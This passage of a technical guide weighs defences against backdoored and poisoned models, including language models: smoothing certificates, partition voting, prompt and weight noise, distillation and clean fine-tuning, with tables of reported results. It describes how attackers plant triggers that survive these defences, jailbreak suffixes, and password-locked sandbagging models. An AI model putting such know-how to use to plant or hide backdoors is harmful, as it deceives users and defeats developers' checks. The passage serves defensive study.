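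A guarantee against two changes does not cover an ordinary backdoor, because even an attacker who poisons a single image with a one-pixel trigger makes three: the pixel in the training image, that image's label and the pixel in the test image. The 36% is also low for a task with two classes, since a program that always answered "1" would be immune to any poisoning and right about half the time. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

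RAB applied Gaussian noise to more realistic images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as well as MNIST and ImageNette. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, or roughly 50 to 60 images, and on 1% of ImageNette. The trigger was one pixel, four pixels or a faint pattern over the whole image, each with length 0.1. The ranges below cover these three triggers.

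| Data | σ | Models | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy | Measured accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 23.1–24.1% | 39.6–41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 24.1–24.5% | 42.8–42.9% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 9.2–15.9% | 29.9–38.6% |

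The last two columns count only triggered images on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model, so an undefended model would score zero. The loss of clean accuracy is small, at most 3.7 points, but the attack is small too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.1 means changing one pixel by a tenth of its range. The certified accuracy on ImageNette is close to the roughly 10% that a model would get by always choosing the same one of the ten classes.

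Defences without a proof sometimes did better than RAB. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, activation clustering, which removes training images that produce unusual internal activity, reached 64.3% accuracy under attack, against 41.2% for RAB. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better, with 42.9% against 31.4% for activation clustering.

### More noise helps only at large radii

Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. At a small radius, a narrow majority is enough, so nearly every correct prediction is certified. Certified accuracy then mostly reflects how well the models have learned, and noise makes them learn worse. At a large radius, weakly smoothed models need a near-unanimous vote, and beyond the limit set by N even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

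Their most detailed figures are for models trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on each training step and adds noise to the step. The table gives certified accuracy on images with a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1.

| Data | σ | Clean accuracy | R = 0.05 | R = 0.1 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.7% | – | – | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
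| MNIST | 2 | 99.4% | – | – | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 72.9% | 67.1% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 75.0% | 72.0% | 71.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% | – | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5 | 83.3% | 74.7% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 42.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 67.4% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 49.7% | 38.9% | – | – |

On the photographs, doubling σ lowered clean accuracy by 15.9 points and certified accuracy by 19.3 points at R = 0.05, but by only 3.8 points at R = 0.5. At a slightly larger radius, the higher noise level would probably give higher certified accuracy. On MNIST, which is easy enough to classify under heavy noise, that crossover falls between R = 0.5 and R = 1. These percentages are much higher than the earlier ones partly because the attack was weak here, succeeding on only 0.2% of MNIST images, 14.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 3.2% of the photographs.

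The pattern is not reliable enough for a defender to choose σ from theory alone. Over six combinations of trigger and trigger length on MNIST, raising σ from 1 to 2 improved certified accuracy at R = 2 in four cases and reduced it in two, in one of them from 91.6% to 49.3%. A defender has to train models at several noise levels and compare their certified accuracy at the radius that matters for the attack.

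### Count poisoned examples instead of measuring triggers

The radius formula is least useful against the simplest attacks, which use large, obvious triggers. Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi in 2021, doesn't depend on the trigger's size. The defender divides the training set into N separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. A poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, regardless of its appearance or label.

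Changing one vote can reduce the leader's margin by two, since the leader loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. The result is therefore safe from r poisoned examples if the margin is greater than 2r. With 100 models and a vote of 80 to 15, the margin of 65 protects against 32 poisoned examples.

The drawback is that each model sees only a fraction of the data. If a defender divides CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 100 parts, each model learns from 500. Even a unanimous vote then protects against only 49 poisoned images, about 0.1% of the training set. More parts raise this maximum, but they also weaken each model and reduce the vote margins on which the certificate depends. During training, computation is less of a problem than the shortage of data. Each example goes to only one model, so training all 100 processes about as many examples as training a single model on the full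 dataset. At run time, however, every prediction requires querying all 100 models.

Later methods are designed to lose less accuracy. Finite Aggregation (2022) lets the parts overlap in a controlled way, and Run-Off Election (2023) holds a second vote between the two leading labels. Bagging draws a random sample of the training data for each model, so a poisoned example may appear in several samples but is absent from most.

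None of these count-based certificates limits what a trigger in the test image can do by itself. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, combine partitions with Gaussian noise on the test image to cover both. Suppose there are two labels, the attacker controls a fraction q = r/N of the models, and the trigger changes the test image by a length ρ. From their theorem, one can work out that the leader keeps its majority if

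(1 − q) Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/(1 − q)) − ρ/σ) > 1/2.

p_A is the leader's share over all models and all random noise on the test image. The factor 1 − q appears because the attacker may completely control the remaining fraction q of the models. With 100 parts and p_A = 0.95, the permitted trigger length is 1.64σ if the training data is clean, 1.45σ with 10 poisoned examples, 0.90σ with 30 and zero with 45. Poisoned examples and trigger size both use up the same margin, so a defender has to choose the two limits together.

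Saxena and colleagues also certify models trained with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the training steps instead of the data. This certificate weakens with every additional pass over the data, so the defender has to trade longer training against a stronger guarantee. They also found that an earlier analysis of the same method did not account for how an attacker's influence grows with the number of poisoned examples, and they had to correct it before comparing results. Anyone relying on a published radius should check whether later work has revised the proof.

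### Combine samples and noise

Defenders can also combine sampling and noise on the training data. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) draw a random sample for each model, add noise to it, and calculate how much an attacker could change the distribution of the result. Their certificate has separate limits for the number of poisoned images, the change to each, and the change to the test image.

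Training each model on a random sample of the images reduces the σ needed, because the sample contains fewer poisoned images. If m of the n training images are poisoned, RAB trains every model on all m, so for a fixed trigger length, σ has to grow with √m. A random sample of k images contains only about km/n poisoned ones, so σ has to grow only with √(km/n).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and the trigger changes each poisoned image and the test image by a length of 0.5. RAB would need a radius of 5. At σ = 1, this requires a leading share of 0.9999997, and establishing a share that high would take about 24 million unanimous models. If each model instead trains on a random sample of 100 images, the sample contains one poisoned image on average. At σ = 1, Rose and Oprea's formula then limits the share of votes the attacker can change to about 27%, so with two labels a leading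 share of 0.77 is enough. At σ = 0.5, the limit is about 50%, and this simple form of the certificate cannot guarantee any prediction.

Experiments also show the improvement. On the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, where each poisoned image and the test image could be changed by a length of up to 1, RAB certified essentially nothing once 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method kept more than 45% certified accuracy at 2%. It therefore tolerates much more poison than RAB, but 45% is still lower than the accuracy of always answering with the same digit. The method also requires 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

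Noise adds little to the certificate once the permitted change is large. On MNIST, in a test with poisoned training images but no trigger in the test image, adding noise extended the certificate substantially when each image could change by a length of 1. At a length of 2, the certificate was almost the same as with sampling alone, whose certificate holds for changes of any size. Sampling without noise was also more accurate when there was no attack. Rose and Oprea recommend sampling alone when the noise needed to hide the trigger would make images impossible to classify.

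Adding noise to the labels is even riskier, because each example has only one label and a model has little else to learn from. Label noise improved on sampling alone only in the two-class tasks, not on the ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the digits 1 and 7, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set.

### When the output is text

All of these experiments use classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier work that tailors smoothing to language tasks, but they run their own tests on images. For a model that writes text, a defender has to decide what to randomise and what counts as a vote.

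A defender can't add Gaussian noise directly to words. They could replace words at random, as Wang and colleagues did with pixels, but this soon destroys the meaning of a sentence. Partitioning suits text better because it leaves each document intact and allows triggers of any length. The certificate would then depend on the number of poisoned documents, which is easier to estimate than a distance between texts.

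In principle, the models could also vote on each successive word. If the margin is greater than 2r at every step, r poisoned documents cannot change the first word, so they cannot change the input to the second vote, and so on. The vote with the smallest margin therefore limits the certificate for the whole answer. Almost every point in ordinary prose has several good continuations, so even models trained on clean data would often disagree. The approach looks more promising for short answers with a fixed form, such as a yes or no, a category or a number.

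### Signs of a badly chosen noise level or radius

A defender should first decide how many examples someone could plausibly poison and how large the trigger might be. A white 3-by-3-pixel patch on a black background has length 3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Across 100 training images, the combined length is s = 30. With 1,000 models, RAB would need σ of at least 12, or twelve times the full range from black to white. Tuning can't make that work, so the defender should use partitions or samples instead.

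Several results suggest that the settings are wrong even if the certificate is valid:

- **The radius is smaller than one realistic trigger.** RAB with σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models can certify at most 0.49. That covers up to 24 images with a trigger of length 0.1 but not a single image with one of length 0.5.
- **Most votes are unanimous, and the radii are all at the limit.** The models can probably tolerate more noise, and raising σ will extend the radius much more cheaply than training more models.
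- **Clean accuracy falls sharply from one noise level to the next.** The models are losing the features they need. The higher level is worth using only if certified accuracy is also higher at the radius the defender cares about.
- **Certified accuracy is no better than a constant answer would achieve.** This is about 50% for two balanced classes and 10% for ten. A high radius is then no evidence of a useful defence.
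- **The certificate barely changes when the permitted trigger length increases.** The protection is coming from the sampling, and the noise may be reducing accuracy for nothing.

The defender should also report how often the system abstains, because someone else has to handle any input whose vote is too close to certify. At the IRS, each abstention sends another filing to a human auditor.

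## Decide whether to add noise to a finished language model

A defender who buys a finished model can add noise to each prompt, to the model's weights or to its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), but not to its training data. On present evidence, none of these methods is reliable enough to be a defender's only protection, and a trainer who expects them can design a backdoor to withstand them.

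### How a malicious trainer defeats smoothing

Smoothing a finished model works only if the model is right on most inputs close to the one in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that a malicious trainer can easily make this false by corrupting the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The neighbourhood holds such a tiny share of ordinary inputs that the model's average accuracy does not noticeably fall. They also cite a 2024 result by Schneider and colleagues, who defeated smoothing even when the trainer was honest, by poisoning the training data.

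Suppose Eve sells a chatbot that gives false advice whenever a user asks about a certain pension fund. A misspelled or reworded question is still about the fund, so every noisy copy of the question gets the false advice. If one prompt in 100,000 is about the fund, the backdoor lowers average accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. A test on 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no question about the fund.

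A certificate does not help here, because it guarantees only that inputs within a certain radius get the same answer, which may be wrong. *Lecture 17*, Alam and Saalmann's (2026) notes on Vafa's lecture, gives this radius for inputs that are lists of numbers. As with smoothed training data, the radius depends only on σ and the vote shares. In a corrupted neighbourhood, nearly all the noisy copies agree on a wrong answer, so the certified radius is large.

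Smoothing can still remove a backdoor that abruptly changes the model's answer at isolated inputs. Eve's tax-evasion backdoor, triggered by a particular spelling of an address, might be one. If most small changes to the address break the trigger, and the model judges the altered filings correctly, the vote restores the right answer.

### Edit the prompt and vote on the answers

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. It is meant to stop jailbreak suffixes, strings of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that the model complies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that random changes at least halved the success of such suffixes at nearly every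 value of q. Because the method edits the whole prompt, a defender doesn't need to know where a suffix is, or whether there is one, and so could use the method unchanged as an oblivious defence against backdoors.

But backdoor triggers can be much shorter than jailbreak suffixes, and random edits often miss a short string. If each character changes independently with probability q, a trigger of L characters stays intact with probability (1 − q)^L.

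| Length of trigger | Survives at q = 5% | Survives at q = 10% | Survives at q = 20% | q needed to break it in half the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 characters, such as "cf" | 90% | 81% | 64% | 29% |
| 12 characters | 54% | 28% | 7% | 5.6% |
| 100 characters | 0.6% | 0.003% | almost never | 0.7% |

At the 29% needed for a two-letter trigger, about 82% of ordinary five-letter words would also contain an error. These figures assume a single wrong character disables the trigger, but an attacker could train the model to respond to misspellings too.

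Semantic Smoothing, a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, is gentler: it paraphrases the prompt in ways meant to preserve its meaning. A paraphrase would probably drop a stray "cf", but it would keep the mention of the pension fund. The defender also needs a second model to write the paraphrases, and has to trust that model.

Running ten edited copies of a prompt takes ten model calls instead of one, and if the copies are paraphrases, writing them takes another ten. A vote also requires some way to tell which answers agree. According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), SmoothLLM has a judge decide whether each response is a successful jailbreak, then returns a random response from the majority group. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't tell a judge what to look for, but can compare short answers, such as a category or a number, directly.

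*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* proposes a scheme that needs less computation for longer answers. It copies the prompt several times, adds noise to each copy's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its words), and chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by a vote among the copies. The defender can limit the voting to the beginning of the answer. If ten copies vote on the first 20 tokens of a 500-token answer, the model generates 680 tokens, 36% more than usual, and reads the prompt ten times. This suits defending against jailbreaks, where the first few words often show whether the model will comply. But a backdoor that inserts a security flaw halfway through a program would act after the voting had ended.

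None of this work measures how often attacks succeed on backdoored models at different edit rates, so a defender cannot use it to choose a safe value of q.

### Add noise to the weights or activations

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to a noise curve for backdoored language models. It assumes that an attacker has poisoned a model's pre-training and that the defender then fine-tunes the model on clean data to classify text. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the last ten layers at every step of fine-tuning, then makes 20 copies of the model with fresh noise. Each copy classifies a differently edited version of the text, and the defender takes a vote. A search concentrates the edits on the passage where changes affect the model's output most. The method therefore looks for a trigger in each input,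 but the defender never has to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

The table shows their results for BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, on film reviews (SST-2) and offensive posts (OffensEval).

| σ | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 attack success | OffensEval clean accuracy | OffensEval attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 91.79% | 18.48% | 94.13% | 38.62% |
| 0.01 | 91.64% | 18.64% | 94.05% | 38.86% |
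| 0.02 | 91.23% | 18.97% | 94.08% | 39.30% |
| 0.04 | 89.98% | 20.15% | 91.36% | 40.35% |

Multiplying the noise by eight lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 and 2.8 points and made the attack slightly more successful, so a defender gains nothing from more noise within this range. Adding votes had diminishing returns. On SST-2, going from 10 copies to 20 reduced attack success from 22.1% to 18.6%, but going to 80 reduced it only to 18.0%. In the examples He and colleagues show, the search settled after about ten steps, so one classification takes roughly 30 model calls.

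Most of the benefit of the noise came from the fine-tuning stage, which a defender with a finished model would skip. He et al. compared adding noise only to the final copies with adding no weight noise at all, keeping the text edits in both cases. Across three attacks and three datasets, noise in the final copies lowered clean accuracy by just 0.1 to 0.5 points, but it lowered attack success by only 1.2 to 3.4 points, far too little to remove a backdoor.

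Comparisons between settings are safer to rely on than the absolute figures. On SST-2, which has only two labels, attack success and accuracy on triggered inputs add up to more than 100%. Either the attack success rate includes some reviews whose correct label was already the attacker's target, or the two figures come from different inputs.

The certificate is also doubtful. For BERT-base on SST-2, He and colleagues report 78.9% certified accuracy when an attacker may change 10% of the tokens, but measured accuracy under their strongest attack was 73.3%. Certified accuracy should be a lower bound, so the measured figure could be lower only if the triggers took up more than a tenth of the text or the certificate was for a different attack. Their proof equates noise in the weights with noise in the data because the average training step is about the same. But a vote among models depends on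 their whole distribution, which can differ even when the averages match.

One of their examples has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. They used the word "not" as a trigger, changing "The movie is worth watching" to "The movie is not worth watching". The defence singled out "is not worth" as suspicious and returned a positive verdict, which they count as a success. But if a real reviewer had written that sentence, the positive verdict would be wrong. In clean text, the words that most influence the output often carry the meaning, so a defender should test such a method on negations, numbers and names.

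He et al. also tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Under their strongest attack, clean accuracy was between 89.2% and 92.2%, and attack success was between 23.7% and 26.8%. Against a different attack, the method was at most 10% better, in relative terms, than no defence. They suggest that larger models are naturally harder to fool. However, they fine-tuned all of BERT's weights but trained only about 35 million parameters for Llama, equal to 0.44% of the full model, so the two tests differed in more than model size.

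### What noise does to larger models

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests, by adding noise to the weights of models with up to about 120 billion parameters. They tried 101 noise levels from σ = 0 to σ = 0.01, with five random draws, and found that output became incoherent above 0.01.

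Two of the tested models were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. This resembles a backdoor because a secret string switches the behaviour. With the right noise and no password, one of them, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored five times as high as usual on school mathematics problems. The other scored about three times as high as usual on questions about hazardous knowledge. Noise can therefore disrupt a behaviour added by training while leaving the underlying skill at least partly usable.

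The result doesn't transfer directly to backdoors. The noise disrupted what these models do without the password, whereas a defender wants to disrupt what a model does with the trigger and keep everything else. Tice and colleagues also report the best score over all noise levels and draws. One large improvement is enough for detection, but a defender has to choose a single setting without knowing which one works. For models told to answer badly, the best σ on the same general-knowledge test was 0.0012 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.0004 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. A noise level tuned on one model can therefore be three times too high or too low for another of similar size.

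Noise in the activations does a different kind of damage, because it can weaken a model's refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found that it raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% in several open-weight models, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Models with deeper safety training were no better protected. A defender who checked only reasoning benchmarks could miss this damage. Noise might weaken unwanted trained behaviours too, but Shahani and Scheutz did not study backdoors.

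*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect when someone has disturbed their activations in these ways. If so, an attacker who trains a model could try to teach it to behave differently under noise. Nobody has demonstrated such a backdoor in this work, but testing only against attackers who do not expect noise would not rule it out.

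Using a single noised copy of the model requires no extra model calls, whether the noise is in the weights or the activations. Taking a vote among several noised copies requires one call per copy. If the noise is in the weights, keeping several copies ready also takes extra memory.

### Damage the weights, then repair the model

A defender can also use much stronger noise and then train the damaged model to work again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, do this in a method called UNDO, whose purpose is to remove knowledge or skills, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It has three steps:

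1. Train the model to suppress the unwanted skill, using examples of it.
2. Make a copy and damage its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged, suppressed model. This is called distillation.

The damage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the original to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = β = 1, the copy is a new, untrained network.

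The damage matters because imitation alone leaves hidden skills in place. Lee and colleagues took a small model that knew English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had learned only English. Their outputs became almost identical, but the bilingual model then relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

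Lee and colleagues tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β = 0.1, on models with 100 and 300 million parameters. They trained each copy until it recovered 95% of the original's performance on the wanted skills or had gone through the pre-training data once. Higher α made the removed skill harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pre-training data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. Running the original model to produce the outputs would add roughly a third to the compute for each step, which could bring the total close to that of full retraining.

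The results were worse on Gemma 2, a ready-made model with 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues set β = 0, so they shrank the weights without adding random noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original training data. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
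| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is about what random guessing among four options would give. Lee and colleagues attribute it to too little training, which is plausible, since 20–35% of Gemma's training data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. At α = 0.25, the setting they used in their main tests, the average loss was 4.88 points.

UNDO does not remove triggers, and Lee and colleagues did not test it on backdoors. The suppression step requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The damage and repair steps could still be useful without it. If the text used for distillation never contains the trigger, the damaged copy gets no direct example of the triggered behaviour, and the backdoor can survive mainly through what is left of the old weights. A common trigger would appear in that text, so the repair step would train the copy on the original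 model's triggered behaviour.

The settings determine how much of the old weights remains. Shrinking the weights alone destroys no information, because anyone could scale them back up. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the random noise is only about 15% as large as the remaining weights, if trained weights are about the size of freshly initialised ones. Lee and colleagues found that β made little difference to relearning, but it could matter more for removing a trigger. Starting from a new network would be the safest option and the most expensive. A developer who already plans to distil a suspect model into a smaller one gets this protection at little extra cost, provided the smaller model does not start from the suspect weights.

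### The missing noise curve

None of these studies plots clean performance and attack success for a backdoored, text-writing model over the full range of noise, from zero to incoherence. An experiment could supply the curve without much training:

- Plant several backdoors in models of, say, 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The triggers should include a rare word, a long phrase and a topic. Train a clean twin for each model. Plant each backdoor a second time with noise present during training, to imitate an attacker who expects the defence.
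- Test each model at about ten noise levels and with five random draws per level, once with a single copy and once with a vote of 20. Express weight noise as a fraction of the typical weight in each layer, so that results are comparable between models. Run the same sweep for prompt edits and activation noise.
- At every level, measure attack success, benchmark scores, the quality of long answers and the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. The clean twin shows how often the attacker's output appears by accident.
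- Repair some of the damaged models on text without triggers, using between 0.01% and 10% of the pre-training data. Give undamaged copies the same training, to separate the effect of the noise from that of further training.

Noise would be worth adding if some level of it reduced attack success to the clean twin's rate while keeping the model's performance acceptable to its users. The reduction would also have to hold for backdoors planted under noise.

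## Set the fine-tuning budget

A defender can also leave out the noise and train the finished model further on clean data. The training budget has to be large enough to remove the backdoor but small enough to preserve the skills that users need. For some backdoors, nobody has found a budget that does both.

### Why clean data removes some backdoors and not others

Suppose the IRS fine-tunes Eve's model on filings that human auditors have checked. If none of those filings come from people on Eve's whitelist, the training never corrects the model for passing their filings. The model can then lose the whitelist only as a side effect of learning something else.

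Let L be the model's loss on the clean data, and let B be the log-probability it gives to the attacker's output on a triggered input. One training step with learning rate η changes B by approximately

ΔB ≈ −η ∇L · ∇B,

where ∇L and ∇B are the directions in weight space that raise L and B fastest. If the backdoor relies on weights that clean inputs hardly use, the dot product is close to zero, and even long training barely affects the backdoor.

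Fine-tuning's side effects on a backdoor can be large. Neural networks tend to lose skills that new training doesn't exercise, including backdoors, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. New behaviour can also spread to triggered inputs and overwrite the backdoor. For example, a model that learns to answer every prompt in a certain style may keep that style even when the prompt contains the trigger.

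An attacker who expects fine-tuning can plant a backdoor that grows stronger when the model is trained on clean tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cui and colleagues did this by aligning the gradients of poisoned examples with those of the clean tasks.

### How much clean data

Xu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They gave ten models a backdoor triggered by a small patch and trained a clean twin of each. They fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the clean data) at a learning rate of 0.02. For fine-pruning, they switched off the least active 30% of channels, then retrained for ten epochs at 0.01. The losses below are for the clean twins, and a backdoor counts as removed if attack success falls to 5% or less.

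| Share of clean data | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
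| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 (a gain) | 10 of 10 |

In fine-pruning, switching off channels seems to account for most of the backdoor removal, and fine-tuning then restores lost accuracy. More fine-tuning data therefore restores more accuracy without changing the removal rate much, and it helps more when pruning has done more damage. In a separate test, a model with no backdoor had 60% of its channels pruned. It lost 27.8 points of accuracy when fine-tuned on 1% of the data and 1.1 points when fine-tuned on all of it.

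As the amount of fine-tuning data grows, the accuracy loss first rises and then falls. This happens because Xu and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so more data also meant more training steps. With 1% of the data, ten epochs show the model 5,000 images, which hardly changes it, so it loses little accuracy but keeps its backdoor. The small loss is therefore no reason to choose 1%. With 10%, the model sees 50,000 images, enough to shift it towards the peculiarities of a small sample. With all the data, it sees 500,000 images, but these are the ones it originally learned from, so fine-tuning resembles continuing the original run and does no harm.

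A defender with only 5% of the data cannot infer from this table that more epochs would help as much as more data, because extra passes over a small sample add training steps without making the sample more representative.

The removal rates also depend on the attack. In BackdoorBench, a public test suite for backdoor attacks and defences, Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related distillation method for 100 epochs on 5% of the data. The three methods removed the patch backdoor in all 33 runs. Against four other attacks, including one whose trigger imitates a reflection, they succeeded in 1 of 69 runs.

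Even for the same patch, the attacker's training recipe changed the result. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the attack still succeeded 2% of the time if the attacker had trained for 100 epochs at 0.01, and 13% of the time if the attacker had trained for 40. A buyer usually can't find out which recipe the seller used.

### How fast to train, and which weights to change

The learning rate matters at least as much as the data. Using 5% of the data and ten epochs, Xu and colleagues removed the patch backdoor from none of 14 models at a learning rate of 0.01, one at 0.02 and all 14 at 0.05. Afterwards, the attack success rate averaged 86%, 61% and 2%, respectively. Matching models without the backdoor lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy at 0.02 and 4.4 points at 0.05.

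They found a similar threshold in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after using 200 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor triggered by a rare string. The table groups 13 full fine-tuning runs of 150 steps each by learning rate and gives the losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Learning rate | Backdoor removed | Attack success left | MMLU points lost, backdoored model | MMLU points lost, clean twin |
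|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0 of 3 runs | 14–64% | 3.2–7.9 | 3.2–4.6 |
| 0.00003 | 1 of 2 | 0–10% | 5.9–8.0 | 5.9–6.2 |
| 0.00004 | 4 of 4 | 0% | 5.4–10.1 | 5.7–8.3 |
| 0.00005 | 4 of 4 | 0% | 8.0–11.9 | 8.5–11.6 |

Every run that removed the backdoor lost at least 5.4 points. Xu and colleagues treat their language-model tests as exploratory, and a better recipe might well reduce the loss. Still, the attacker in these tests was weak and had used only 150 training steps to insert the backdoor.

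Four more runs used learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.001, apparently with low-rank updates, and left attack success at 94% or more. A low-rank update, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction on top of them. This is attractive for large models because it needs much less memory. But the frozen weights still contain the backdoor, so the correction has to cancel it rather than erase it.

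Varying the amount of data gave no clear result for the language model. With 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00004, the clean twin lost 13.4 points with 250 examples, 7.5 with 1,000 and 14.4 with 4,000. The backdoor disappeared every time. Xu and colleagues tested only one backdoored model and one twin, and two runs became briefly unstable, so the differences may be noise. Even 4,000 examples are a tiny fraction of such a model's original training data, so the test is weak evidence about the right-hand side of the hump.

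As a rough rule, both removal and damage grow with the sum of the learning rate over all steps, but this is too simple to plan with. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication study on Llama models, found that a learning rate of 0.0003 removed backdoors from 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, while 0.0001 took more than ten times as long. If only the sum mattered, it would have taken three times as long. A defender who lowers the rate to be careful and trains proportionally longer may therefore be left with a working backdoor.

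### What else the model forgets

Most research on forgetting treats it as a fault to avoid. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on three new tasks and measured the average change on nine older abilities, from coding to refusing harmful requests. The right settings made forgetting much milder:

- **Chemistry questions.** The settings with the best balance gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the old ones. The settings with the highest new-task score gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1.
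- **Choosing software tools.** A lower learning rate and smaller batches gave up 1.0 point on the new task and kept 9.3 more on the old ones.
- **Bar exam questions.** The best balance gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9. With the loss limited to 2 points, the gain was only 7.3.

A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Training for fewer epochs would not have prevented the worst losses, because they began early in training. Smaller batches didn't increase forgetting as long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which performance collapsed.

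These findings help a defender less than they appear to, because a backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, and settings that protect old abilities may protect it too. Joshi and colleagues did not test this. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the gentlest settings generally left the backdoor working. Removing a persistent backdoor may resemble the bar exam task, where a strict limit on forgetting also prevents most of the desired change.

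The choice of data involves the same trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on forgetting per step that is proportional to η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. If one dataset produces four times the loss of another, the defender has to halve the learning rate to keep the same bound. Text close to what the model would write anyway has a low loss and does little damage, but it changes the model less than unfamiliar text does. The larger change from unfamiliar text can help remove a backdoor, but it can also harm the model's other abilities.

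Models also differ in how easily they forget. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links longer pre-training to more forgetting during later fine-tuning. Low learning rates only partly reduce this forgetting. Studies listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) report MMLU losses of about 2% to 10%, and in one, larger models forgot more. Xu and colleagues trained three models for the same 40 steps. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.0 MMLU points, Llama-3.2-3B lost 5.1 and Mistral-7B lost 33.7, so a budget that suits one model can badly damage another of the same size.

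The MMLU losses in the backdoor experiments may also understate the damage users would notice. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss occurred on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

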